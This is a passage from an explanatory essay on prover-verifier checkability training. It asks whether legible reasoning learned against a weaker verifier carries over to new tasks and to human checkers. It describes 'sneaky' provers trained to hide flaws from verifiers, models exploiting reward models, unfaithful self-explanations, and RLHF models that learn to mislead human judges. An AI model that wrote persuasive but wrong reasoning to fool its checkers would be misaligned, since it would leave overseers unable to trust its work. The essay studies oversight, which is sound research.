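# Does training AI models to show checkable reasoning carry over to new tasks and to human checkers?

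## What is being asked, and the terms needed

Large language models solve many problems by writing out their working before they answer. Checkability training rewards a model both for being right and for showing working that a person or another system can check. During training, a weaker model or a computer program usually does the checking. Researchers hope that a model trained to write arithmetic solutions that a weaker model can check will also write clearly on other subjects and for people.

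OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) includes a school problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. How old is the father? After five rounds of checkability training, OpenAI's model wrote down Aliya's age, multiplied it by 3 to get 9 for Shawna, then multiplied 9 by 5 and answered 45. Anyone who can multiply can check each line. An invented solution to the same problem might read, "57 less 12; or 6² + 9; or 22.5 twice. 45." The answer and the arithmetic are correct, but this solution is hard to check. The last two calculations have nothing to do with the ages. The first does, because 57 is the sum of all three ages and 12 is the sum of the two younger ones, but a reader has to solve the problem first to see that.

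The invented solution resembles real model output. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, the study behind OpenAI's example, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained one model solely for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, worked each question in several ways, and became largely unintelligible late in training, though the answers were still correct.

### Why training on answers can spoil the working

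A model's chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the text it writes while working out an answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that in the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, any long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through this text, which serves as working memory. The solution is the worked answer that a checker receives. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, the trace and the solution were the same text. Many later systems keep them separate, and some companies show outsiders only a summary of the trace.

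Reinforcement learning on final answers works by trial and reward. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives an early and well-documented recipe. For each question the model writes 16 attempts. A program compares each final answer with the known one and pays a reward *r*, here simplified to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each attempt *i* then receives an "advantage",

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

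and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. How the working reads does not enter into it. The lucid 45 and the garbled 45 earn the same. (DeepSeek also paid a reward for format, but only for putting the reasoning and the answer between the proper markers.)

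The recipe raised the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the traces it produced were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the successor model, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language and accepted a slight loss of performance. This loss is a small example of what researchers call a legibility tax, the accuracy a model gives up to be checkable as well as correct.

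Outcome training does not reward readable reasoning, but it does not penalise it either, so a model's reasoning can remain readable. Models first learn from an enormous body of human writing, and Korbak and colleagues expect them to keep using ordinary language by default. They worry that this will fade as developers put more computing power into outcome training. *Monitorability* is how well a reader of the trace can predict or detect properties of the model's behaviour. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that training on checkable answers sometimes improves it, though the gains depended strongly on the training data.

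### Legible to whom

Legibility is how well a given reader can follow and check a piece of reasoning. It depends on the reader, so a reasoning trace in Chinese may be clear to one person but useless to someone who doesn't read Chinese, and a good student may be unable to follow a proof that a specialist reads in a minute.

Authors disagree about which reader to use when defining legibility, as Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) complain in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. Kirchner and colleagues count a model's output as legible to a verifier if the verifier accepts its correct solutions (completeness) and is not fooled by similar-looking wrong ones (soundness). Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, instead ask whether a person with the user's command of language can follow the text, and use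 an AI rater to estimate the answer. A confused trace full of false starts can still get full marks on their scale if a person can follow it. Following a text requires understanding it, and checking it requires noticing errors, so a high score on either measure is weak evidence of a high score on the other.

The *prover* is the model that writes the solution. A *verifier* is any program or model that judges whether a solution is correct, and the *training verifier* is the one whose verdicts are used to compute the prover's reward. The *checker* is whoever judges the solution at test time, which may be the training verifier, another model, or a person. A *false acceptance* occurs when a checker approves an incorrect solution.

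### Correctness, faithfulness and persuasion

Legible text can be wrong. OpenAI also trained its prover to write misleading solutions, and one of these correctly derives Shawna's age as 9, then gives 5 times 9 as 36. A reader spots the error at once because the working is clear. The garbled solution gives the right answer, 45, but nobody can check its working.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a text reflects how the model reached its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That explanation is a legible and sound proof that the answer is 95, but it is a false account of how the model computed it.

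How much faithfulness matters depends on the reader's purpose. An unfaithful derivation can still show that an answer is right, as long as the derivation holds, but it may mislead someone reading the trace for signs of bad intent. Close reading does not always reveal which remarks affect the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) compared two similar-looking self-checking remarks from a single trace by restarting the model many times from each point. One remark left the chance of reaching the final answer unchanged, while the other raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Still, legibility and faithfulness can improve together. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training for faithfulness alone raised an AI rater's legibility scores by an average of 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

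*Persuasiveness* is a text's power to make a reader accept its conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true. It too depends on the reader. Early in training, Kirchner and colleagues' misleading prover answered a problem about Alex, who makes 120 glasses of lemonade and sells 60% of them. The answer discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade", speculated about pressure from Alex's relatives, and never worked out how many glasses were left. The small verifier gave it a high score, but few people would have.

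Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, offer a way to measure the difference. They showed 14 AI judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, with or without an explanation. A plain justification cut the judges' average rejection of wrong answers from 42.4% to 29.7%. It cut their rejection of right answers as well, from 23.3% to 12.6%. To separate discernment from mere willingness to agree, Cai and colleagues computed

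d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A judge who can tell right from wrong has a high d′, however lenient or strict that judge may be. Explanations made the judges more lenient and left d′, on average, about where it was. By this measure the explanations were persuasive without being much use for checking. A legible explanation ought to raise d′ for its reader.

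People don't naturally resist persuasion by an AI assistant that is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant. When they never learned the right answers, an assistant that always argued for wrong answers persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that always argued for right answers. Jones and colleagues count the two as equally persuasive.

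### The two questions

Suppose the prover has learned to write solutions that the training verifier can judge, at least on problems like those it practised on. Does this skill carry over to new tasks, and does it carry over to human checkers?

New tasks introduce *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it has to perform on. Learned systems often do worse after such a shift, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that modern language models remain vulnerable to many kinds of it. The new task may differ in subject, format or difficulty. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) reports an example involving difficulty, in which two fairly small models trained on a task with two reasoning steps solved it perfectly at that length but failed almost completely at other lengths.

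A new task can differ from the training tasks by a little or a lot. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a model on graduate-level science questions and used a broad academic exam and a mathematics competition as out-of-distribution tests. These tests change the subject, but every question still has a short answer and an answer key. A contract or a medical opinion differs much more from the training questions.

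Putting a person in the verifier's place is another sort of change. The problems can stay exactly as they were while the reader's knowledge, patience and blind spots all differ. Crossing the two changes gives four situations:

| | The training verifier checks | A person checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar task** | The situation that training rewards | Tests carry-over to human checkers |
| **New task** | Tests carry-over to new tasks | Tests both at once |

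Kirchner and colleagues' human experiment belongs in the top right-hand cell, since their contractors judged the same kind of school problem on which the prover had trained. They say they did not study other domains. Most people hoping to use this training in practice need it to work in the bottom right-hand cell, where people check reasoning on new tasks. Success in both neighbouring cells would not show that it does. Someone checking school arithmetic can redo the sum, and so may do well even with a mediocre explanation, but someone checking an unfamiliar proof has to rely on the explanation alone.

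The bottom left-hand cell is hard to interpret because the training verifier is also a learned system and may judge new kinds of problem poorly. If it rejects a good solution to one, the prover may not be at fault.

### What a "fixed" verifier can be

The phrase "training against a fixed verifier," often used in discussions of carry-over, covers at least three arrangements that teach the prover different things.

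A *formal program* checks work using rules that were not learned through training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual ones: the algebra system SymPy and the proof checkers Lean and Isabelle for mathematics, and unit tests for code. Kirchner and colleagues used SymPy to compare final answers, ignoring the working. Lean checks every step of a proof, but the proof must be written in Lean's own language, which most people cannot read. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes rewards from exact checks as reliable and says the model cannot manipulate them directly. This is mostly true, though code can pass a weak set of tests and still be wrong.

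A *frozen model* is a learned verifier whose parameters do not change while the prover trains. Unlike a proof checker, it can judge ordinary prose. But its weaknesses also stay fixed, so a prover that trains against it for long enough is likely to find them. DeepSeek chose not to use learned reward models on reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining the reward models to keep up would have taken a lot of computing.

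Kirchner and colleagues accepted that drawback and used a model *retrained between rounds*. They kept the verifier fixed while the prover trained. Before the next round, they trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the previous provers' solutions, some of them misleading. "Fixed" here means fixed within a round. The lemonade trick appeared in the first round after the start, and by the later rounds the wrong solutions that still scored well contained subtler flaws.

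How the checker is set up affects what we should expect to carry over. A prover that learns to exploit the blind spots of one frozen model learns nothing that helps a human reader. Retraining the checker removes some of those blind spots, which makes the prover more likely, though far from certain, to write clearly. A prover that satisfies Lean has produced a proof, which is stronger than an argument that convinces either kind of model, but a person may not be able to follow it.

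### Why it matters whether the skill carries over

This kind of checkability training requires knowing which solutions are right, and that knowledge is scarce outside mathematics, code and a few similar fields. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading methods, says that standard training on verifiable answers fails for the vast majority of real-world tasks because no program can confirm that a response is correct. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that rewards based on verifiable answers, where they exist, usually capture only a narrow notion of quality. Kirchner and colleagues therefore suggest that legibility might be learned on tasks with known answers and then generalise to tasks without them.

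People could supply the missing verdicts, but slowly. DeepSeek's first reasoning model trained for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts per step, or about 5.3 million attempts. Kirchner and colleagues set a limit of 45 seconds for school problems. At that rate, judging all the attempts would take about 66,000 hours, more than thirty years of full-time work for one person. Competition mathematics would take far longer per attempt.

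Even if human approval were easy to collect, it would not necessarily be the right thing to reward. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested models after ordinary training on human preferences, giving human judges three to ten minutes per answer. The models became better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The rate at which judges approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems.

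## What theory guarantees when the checker or the task changes

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how a checker with little computing power can safely use help from a powerful prover it has no reason to trust. In an *interactive proof*, the prover supplies an argument, and the checker tests it by a set procedure before accepting or rejecting the claim. Under the strict definitions used here, completeness means that some prover can always convince the checker of a true claim, and soundness means that no prover can convince it of a false one, except perhaps with some small probability.

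Checkability training keeps both requirements but replaces the procedure that made them provable, which somebody had designed and analysed, with a neural network that has learned from examples. Some of the old guarantees still hold in a weaker form, but few of them extend to another checker or another kind of task.

### The prover-verifier game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang et al., 2021) recasts the interactive proof as a game between two neural networks. The verifier has to answer a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover earns its reward whenever the verifier answers yes, right or wrong, so the two cooperate when yes is the right answer and compete otherwise. In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether a small grid of red and blue pixels contained a blue plus sign. It could inspect only part of the grid, and the prover could tell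 it where to look. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the blue plus if there was one. Otherwise it sent those of the most convincing patch, and the verifier looked there and answered no.

Whether such a game leads to real checking depends on who commits to a strategy first. A verifier that sees the question before committing can adopt the strategy "give this answer" and ignore the prover. If the prover commits first, it does best by sending uninformative messages, because the verifier would use any information to answer no when no is right. The game works best when the verifier commits first, before seeing the question, and the prover then makes its best response. A stable outcome of a game with a leader and a follower is called a *Stackelberg equilibrium*. Anil and colleagues prove that the equilibria under this order of play are exactly the complete and sound protocols, assuming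 at least one of the available verifiers is capable of complete and sound checking.

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to worked solutions. Let *x* be a problem and *z* a solution, and let c(x, z) be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The verifier gives each solution a score v(x, z) between 0 and 1. The prover plays two roles, writing a helpful solution h(x) or a misleading one s(x). The two requirements then become:

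- **Completeness:** for every problem x, c(x, h(x)) = 1 and v(x, h(x)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every problem x and every prover s, if c(x, s(x)) = 0 then v(x, s(x)) = 0.

The verifier's loss is an average over an equal mixture of helpful and misleading solutions, and it is zero only when every score matches the solution's correctness. The prover's reward must be higher for any solution that fits the assigned role (correct for the helpful role, incorrect for the misleading one) than for any solution that does not. Among solutions that fit the role, the reward must increase with the verifier's score.

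Under these conditions, their Theorem 1 equates two things: a verifier and helpful prover that are complete and sound, and a verifier-first Stackelberg equilibrium.

To prove this, suppose first that the pair is complete and sound. The helpful prover already gets the highest reward it can. The misleading prover can write a wrong solution, which scores 0, or a correct one, which gets an even lower reward. The verifier's loss is zero. Nobody gains by changing, so this is an equilibrium. Now suppose there is an equilibrium but one of the properties fails. If the helpful prover gets some problem wrong, it would get a higher reward by solving it correctly. If the verifier gives a correct solution from the helpful prover less than the full score, its loss is above zero. If some wrong solution scores above zero, the misleading prover could get a higher reward by switching to it. Each case contradicts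 the assumption of equilibrium.

### How little of this carries over

Theorem 1 concerns a single verifier and no other reader. A verifier could work out every answer itself and compare it with the prover's. It would be complete and sound, but it would accept the garbled solution to the problem about Shawna's father as readily as the clear one, since both end in 45. So a perfect equilibrium can include solutions that no person can follow.

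A prover needs to explain its answer only if the verifier is too weak to solve the problem alone. Kirchner and colleagues assume such a verifier in their experiments, but their proof assumes that the verifier's loss is zero at equilibrium, which a weak verifier may be unable to achieve. The theorem is therefore most likely to apply to strong verifiers, which give the prover the least reason to write clearly.

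The guarantee does not cover new tasks. The proof applies only to problems that have a non-zero probability in training, because the verifier's loss is an average over those problems. If training used only school arithmetic, a verifier could judge arithmetic perfectly, accept every legal argument, and still be at equilibrium.

The theorem also lets the prover be any deterministic mapping from problems to solutions. Real language models choose their words partly at random and can represent only some of these mappings. Because the theorem allows any such prover, soundness means rejecting every possible wrong solution, which no finite set of tests can establish. Kirchner and colleagues therefore look for approximate versions of both properties, and they note that training is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium efficiently.

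Anil and colleagues tried to approximate a worst case by freezing the verifier, then either training the prover further or adjusting its messages directly to raise the verifier's score. On the plus-sign task, at least 99% of the frozen verifier's yes answers were still right, compared with none for a verifier trained only with a cooperative prover. Training against an opponent clearly made the verifier harder to fool, at least in a toy setting. They acknowledge that false proofs that fool the verifier could still exist but be hard to find, and each test used the same verifier throughout.

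### Verifiers with a proof of soundness

A verifier designed by hand avoids some of these problems. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train models to convince a verifier that has been mathematically proved sound. Their experiment uses the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest whole number that divides both exactly.

Suppose a model outputs 6 as the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, with the numbers −1 and 3 as proof. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that (−1 × 84) + (3 × 30) = 6. The first check establishes that 6 is a common divisor. The second establishes that no common divisor is larger, since any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide their sum in this equation, which is 6. A wrong answer always fails at least one check. The answer 3 passes the first but fails the second, because no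 whole-number multiples of 84 and 30 add up to 3. The answer 12 fails the first because 12 does not divide 30, even though multiples of 84 and 30 can add up to 12.

For any input, any wrong answer and any prover, however powerful, the verifier accepts with probability at most *s*, the soundness error (zero in this example). The model's guarantee is only an average over inputs drawn from a particular distribution. The model is "β-self-proving" if, with probability at least β over those inputs, it gives an answer and convinces the verifier that the answer is correct. Its answer is therefore correct with probability at least β − *s* on inputs from that distribution.

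Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. After learning from examples of accepted proofs, it gave the right answer 98.8% of the time but proved it only 60.3% of the time. Further training with the verifier's verdict as reward raised the proof rate to 78.3%. A separate model, whose training examples also showed intermediate steps of the calculation, reached 96.0%.

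If the model is given numbers of a kind that was rare in its training, it may prove far fewer of its answers. But the user will see those failures as rejections and will not be left with a convincing false proof. The check also works for human readers, regardless of how the model was trained, because anyone who can multiply and divide can follow the program's procedure on paper.

The drawback is that somebody has to write the verifier. In principle, interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. But each proof needs an exact definition of a right answer, and no such definition exists for whether a contract treats a tenant fairly. Amit and colleagues' methods also require a separate model for each kind of problem.

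### Verifiers that learn from examples

A verifier for reasoning in ordinary prose usually has to be learned. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) examines how many examples this takes and what kinds of change the learned verifier can withstand. It assumes that a family *H* of candidate verifiers includes one that judges every reasoning step correctly, and the learner has to find that verifier or one close to it.

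Their *simple verifier* learns from reasoning traces in which somebody has marked the first faulty step, if there is one. To have confidence 1 − δ that the verifier errs on at most a share ε of new traces from the same source, it is enough to have

(1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

examples, where |H| is the number of candidates. With a million candidates, an error of 5% and a confidence of 99%, that comes to only 369 traces.

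The guarantee depends on the traces coming "from the same source". When a verifier flags a model's fourth step as faulty, the model may rewrite that step and try again, and this feedback has then produced a trace from outside the distribution on which the verifier trained. Checkability training causes this kind of shift deliberately, by rewarding the prover for moving towards whatever scores well.

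Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stronger, *trustable* verifier. On most problems from the training distribution, it must reject every faulty trace, even one unlike any of the training examples. This guarantee does not extend to problems from other distributions.

The amount of data this requires depends on how many correct solutions each problem has. The formula above still holds if each problem has only a few, the learner sees all of them, and the set of possible reasoning steps is finite. In the example, 369 problems would be enough. If there are many correct solutions and the learner sees just one at random for each problem, the requirement grows in proportion to |H| itself. With the same million candidates, the bound for a verifier that accepts 90% of correct solutions on 95% of problems is about 139 million examples.

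The method behind that second figure keeps every candidate verifier that has accepted all the correct examples so far, and accepts a new trace only if all the remaining candidates accept it. The true verifier is always among them, so the method never accepts a faulty trace and stays sound even when the task changes. But it may reject nearly every trace on unfamiliar problems, which would make it of little use there.

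Balcan and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid this requirement in general. Suppose all possible traces are divided into 100 equal blocks, and exactly one unknown block contains the faulty ones. Each correct example rules out at most one block, so after 25 examples at least 75 blocks could still be the faulty one. A verifier that accepts half of all correct traces must accept some from at least 25 of those 75, and the chance that the faulty block is among them is at least one in three. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of blocks. If the learner must choose its verifier from the original family, the same lower bound applies even when soundness is the only requirement.

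This is a worst case, built so that no block gives any information about another. Far fewer examples can be enough when the candidates have a helpful structure. For example, suppose each candidate accepts exactly those traces that use only axioms from a certain set. With *n* axioms there are 2ⁿ candidates, but a number of examples proportional to *n* is enough. Nobody has shown whether clear English reasoning is closer to the axiom case or the block case.

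An overly cautious checker can also do harm when a model learns from its verdicts. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) analyses verifiers that learn as they go and derives the best possible trade-off between wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting steps. It includes an artificial case in which rejecting one good step sends the generating model down a different path, which contains a hidden error of a kind that almost never appeared in the training examples.

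### Putting a person in the verifier's place

None of these results relates one checker's mistakes to another's. A simple piece of bookkeeping does. Take a set of incorrect solutions and show each of them to both the training verifier and a person. Every solution that the person accepts is one that the verifier either accepted or rejected, so

P(person accepts) = P(both accept) + P(verifier rejects, person accepts).

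The verifier accepts at least as many solutions as the two of them accept together. Hence

P(person accepts) ≤ P(verifier accepts) + P(verifier rejects, person accepts).

The human false acceptance rate is at most the verifier's rate plus the share of wrong solutions that the verifier rejects but the person accepts. Only the verifier's rate is observable during training.

The bound can rise even when the verifier improves. Suppose that before training, the verifier accepts 10% of the incorrect solutions and the person accepts another 5% that the verifier rejects, so the bound is 15%. After training, the verifier accepts only 2%, but the prover writes smoother solutions and the person accepts another 20% that the verifier rejects, which raises the bound to 22%.

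In this example, training improved the verifier's score but raised the person's actual error rate, not just the bound on it. That error rate was at most 15% before training. Afterwards it is at least 20%, because it can never be lower than the share that only the person accepts.

Similarly, the share of correct solutions that a person wrongly rejects is at most the share that the verifier wrongly rejects plus the share that the verifier accepts but the person rejects. For both correct and incorrect solutions, the only way to learn the added share is to have people judge some of the solutions.

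A guarantee for human checkers is possible, but it needs strong assumptions. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, model a person who tests a claim through a series of small checks, for instance by comparing randomly chosen entries in a conference schedule with the original records. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done properly, and *c* the lowest chance that the person does the check properly. A false claim then passes a check, as the person really performs it, with probability at most

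1 − c(1 − q).

Each passed check multiplies a running total by the inverse of this number. The total starts at 1. The person accepts the claim when the total reaches 1/δ and rejects it at the first failed check. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, whatever the prover writes.

Suppose a proper check exposes a false claim half the time, and the person wants to accept at most 5% of false claims. A person who makes no mistakes needs five passes, since a false claim has a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five. If the person may botch one check in ten, each pass is slightly weaker evidence, so six are needed. These mistakes can also make the person reject true claims. Even if the model answers every question adequately, the guaranteed chance that a true claim survives six checks is only 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

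The hard part is *c*, which has to hold after every possible reply, including one written to make the person make a mistake. Persuasive prose could lower it. Zhang and colleagues ran their simulations with language models in both roles, so they have no estimate of *c* for people. To apply their theorem to human checkers, somebody would have to measure *c* against adversarial text.

### Moving to a new task

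A second bound covers the case where the checker stays the same but the tasks change. It uses the *total variation distance* between two distributions, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same item.

Let *E* be the set of problems and solutions that the checker judges wrongly. The probability of *E* on the new tasks equals its probability on the old ones plus the difference between the two. By definition, that difference cannot exceed the total variation distance. So

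error on new tasks ≤ error on old tasks + total variation distance.

If the checker errs on 3% of the old items and the distance between the old and new tasks is 40%, its error on the new tasks is at most 43%. Tossing a coin would give an error of 50% on a test with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

A distance of 40% can arise when 60% of the new items come from the old distribution and the other 40% are of a kind that never appeared in training. The checker errs on 3% of the familiar items, which adds 1.8 percentage points to its overall error. Its error on the unfamiliar items could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so its overall error could be anywhere from 1.8% to 41.8%, a range too wide to be very informative.

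The bound is even less informative when the subject itself changes. School arithmetic and contract law have no problems in common, so the total variation distance between them is 1 and the bound exceeds 100%. Adding the same harmless sentence to the start of every arithmetic problem would also produce a distance of 1, because total variation counts any difference in the text, whether or not it makes checking harder. A useful prediction would need a measure of distance that reflects the skills a checker uses, which the theorems above do not provide.

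The distance also has to account for the solutions, since *E* contains both problems and solutions. Further training can change how the prover writes even when the problems stay the same, so an error rate measured before that training may no longer hold.

The checker and the task can change together. If people accept 22% of incorrect solutions on the old task, the most the earlier figures allow, and the incorrect solutions on the new task are at a distance of 40% from the old ones, people may accept as many as 62% of the incorrect solutions on the new task.

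### The informal case for transfer

Because the theorems leave so much open, most of the hope for carry-over rests on an informal argument, which starts from the premise that weak models and people share some limits. Neither can solve a hard problem unaided in the time available, and both lose track of a solution that skips several steps. Kirchner and colleagues used small verifiers as stand-ins for people partly because the verifiers are cheaper, and partly because they thought that making text checkable by less capable models might gradually make it easier for people to check too.

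The weaknesses of small models and human checkers overlap only partly. A small model may make mistakes with a percentage that most people understand, but it doesn't miss errors out of boredom in a long solution, as a person might. Anil and colleagues suggest choosing verifiers whose design is aligned with human perception. This would strengthen the premise, but no one knows how to do it for reasoning.

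The next premise is that real structure is the surest way to satisfy a weak verifier. If the prover names each quantity and does one operation at a time, the verifier can confirm a solution it could not have found. This premise depends on the misleading prover writing wrong solutions that copy every superficial feature of a good one. Correct solutions then differ only in that their working stands up to checking.

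The argument then depends on such structure helping every reader. That is plausible for correct solutions but less so for catching errors, because breaking an argument into steps does not ensure that someone will notice the bad one. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2020) in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. Some judges flagged invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

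Carry-over to new tasks also requires that the habit of writing checkable reasoning not be tied to the subject. Kirchner and colleagues expect that training on diverse domains could achieve this. However, "one operation per line" has no obvious equivalent in an argument about a tenancy agreement, so the model would have to learn something more general than how to lay out a sum.

### The informal case against it

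The opposing argument is that training rewards a verifier for predicting correctness, however it does so. If wrong solutions tend to be longer or use certain phrases, the verifier can score well by detecting those features without examining the reasoning. Anil and colleagues call such a giveaway the prover's "tell", and Kirchner and colleagues raise the same concern about their own verifiers.

The second premise is that optimisation will find these weaknesses, even without any intention to deceive. Some solutions happen to contain wording that the verifier overrates, and training makes that wording more common.

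The last of the three premises, that the weaknesses are specific to the verifier, is the least secure. Some are specific to it, and people would not be fooled by the solution about the meaning of the word "lemonade". Others, such as a tendency to trust a confident tone, may be common to models and people. If so, a wrong solution that fooled the verifier this way would fool the person too.

Retraining the verifier between rounds can remove only the cues that the misleading prover has already exploited, and it does not address mistakes that only people make.

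Both arguments can be partly right, since training might make correct solutions clearer to everyone while the remaining incorrect ones become harder for people to spot. The arguments conflict over the share of incorrect solutions that the verifier rejects but people accept. If the gains come from real structure in the solutions, that share should stay level or fall as training proceeds. If the prover is mostly adapting to one verifier, the share has no reason to fall, and smoother prose may well raise it.

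## How a model is trained to be checkable by a weaker model

Whether a prover learns clear structure or only the quirks of one verifier depends on which solutions the verifier is trained on and how the prover is rewarded for convincing it. This section starts with the procedure of Kirchner and colleagues, who introduced checkability training.

### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues took both models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. In the main experiment, the prover had used roughly a thousand times as much computing power as the verifier in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Both models had also had a little extra training on mathematical writing, some of it human-written proofs. For problems, the researchers used a public set of grade-school word problems and added 100,000 more generated by ChatGPT. They randomly assigned half of the combined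 set to the verifier and half to the prover. The verifier therefore scores solutions to problems it has never trained on, so it cannot have memorised the answers.

Each round begins with the verifier. It reads a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem and gives each a score *V*, which can be any number, positive or negative. Its loss for the pair is

−ln σ(V_correct − V_incorrect),

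where σ squeezes the difference into a value between 0 and 1. If the correct solution scores 2 points more than the incorrect one, σ is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points less, the loss is 2.13. Since only the difference counts, a small penalty on V² keeps the scores from drifting far from zero. Because the labels depend only on the final answer, a solution that reaches 45 through two mistakes that cancel out counts as correct.

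The prover then trains on its own half of the problems. For each problem, it is randomly assigned one of two roles, which it can identify only from the prompt. In the helpful role, it is prompted to explain every step in detail. In the misleading role, which Kirchner and colleagues call "sneaky", it is also prompted to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid, and not to point the flaw out. Both roles use the same weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour.

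After each round, the training process resets both models to their starting points and keeps only the prover's solutions. The next verifier trains on a mix of solutions from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds. Half of these solutions are correct, and there are no more of them than in earlier rounds. The fifth round's prover has therefore trained only against the fifth round's verifier, so if it writes better than earlier provers, the cause must be a better verifier or chance.

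### What four solutions would earn

The prover's reward depends on how each solution scores relative to the others the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. Let V′ be a solution's score minus the mean score of that group. If V′ is zero or less, the reward is −1, whether or not the answer is right. If V′ is above zero, the reward is V′ when the answer fits the role (right in the helpful role, wrong in the misleading role) and −V′ when it does not.

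Suppose the prover writes four solutions to the problem about Shawna's father. Two are the clear solution and the garbled one, which both reach 45. Another, from the third round of OpenAI's training, makes Shawna five times as old as Aliya instead of three times. Its arithmetic is correct, but it gets 15 for Shawna and 75 for her father. The last one rambles and reaches 40. The scores in this table are invented, and their mean is 0.3.

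| Solution | Verifier's score V | V′ | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the misleading role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 45 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Garbled, 45 | −0.6 | −0.9 | −1 | −1 |
| Polished, 75 | 1.0 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0.7 |
| Rambling, 40 | −1.0 | −1.3 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the two solutions that reach 45 are now 2.5 points apart, and the whole difference comes from the verifier.

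In the helpful column, the garbled right answer also gets a lower reward than the polished wrong one. This breaks a condition of the equilibrium theorem, which requires any solution that fits its role to get a higher reward than any that does not. Kirchner and colleagues broke the condition on purpose, to train the prover to put convincing the verifier first. They also tried a reward that puts correctness first. It gives V to every solution that fits the role and a flat −2 to every one that does not, so in the helpful role the four solutions would get 1.8, −0.6, −2 and −2. This reward is closer to the theory, but training with it worked less well.

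### Whether later verifiers are harder to fool

Within each round, the prover becomes steadily more convincing in both roles. Eventually its wrong solutions score as well as its right ones, and the main experiment stopped each round at that point. In later rounds the prover needed more training steps to reach that point. This could mean the verifier had improved, or that learning to be helpful interfered with learning to mislead, since the same weights had to do both.

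Kirchner and colleagues trained separate provers only to mislead, using three rewards: the main one, the one that puts correctness first, and the verifier's score alone. Over five rounds, all three kinds of attack generally needed more steps to succeed. After the initial round, none of them fooled a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute within 8,000 steps. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three until round 4. The provers all came from one model family and worked on one kind of problem, and Kirchner and colleagues call their set of attacks far from complete.

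The wrong solutions changed as well. In the initial round, one about the length of three exams claims that 45 + 90 is 110, 3 × 60 is 150, and 150 − 110 is 33. By round 3, the errors are fewer and better hidden. In one problem, two flatmates have 1,150 square feet to paint, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400. The solution divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons instead of three and charges each flatmate $100 instead of $75. The division is the only error. When GPT-4 rated short portions of the wrong solutions, the average rating rose from round to round while the lowest stayed very low, which means the flaw was now confined to one place but GPT-4 could still detect it.

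Another test gave each verifier a set of solutions from the helpful prover of the same round, half of them correct, and checked whether the solution it rated highest was correct. It was correct more often in later rounds. Both models change between rounds, so the improvement could come from the verifier judging solutions better, the prover writing more clearly, or both.

### How weak the verifier can be

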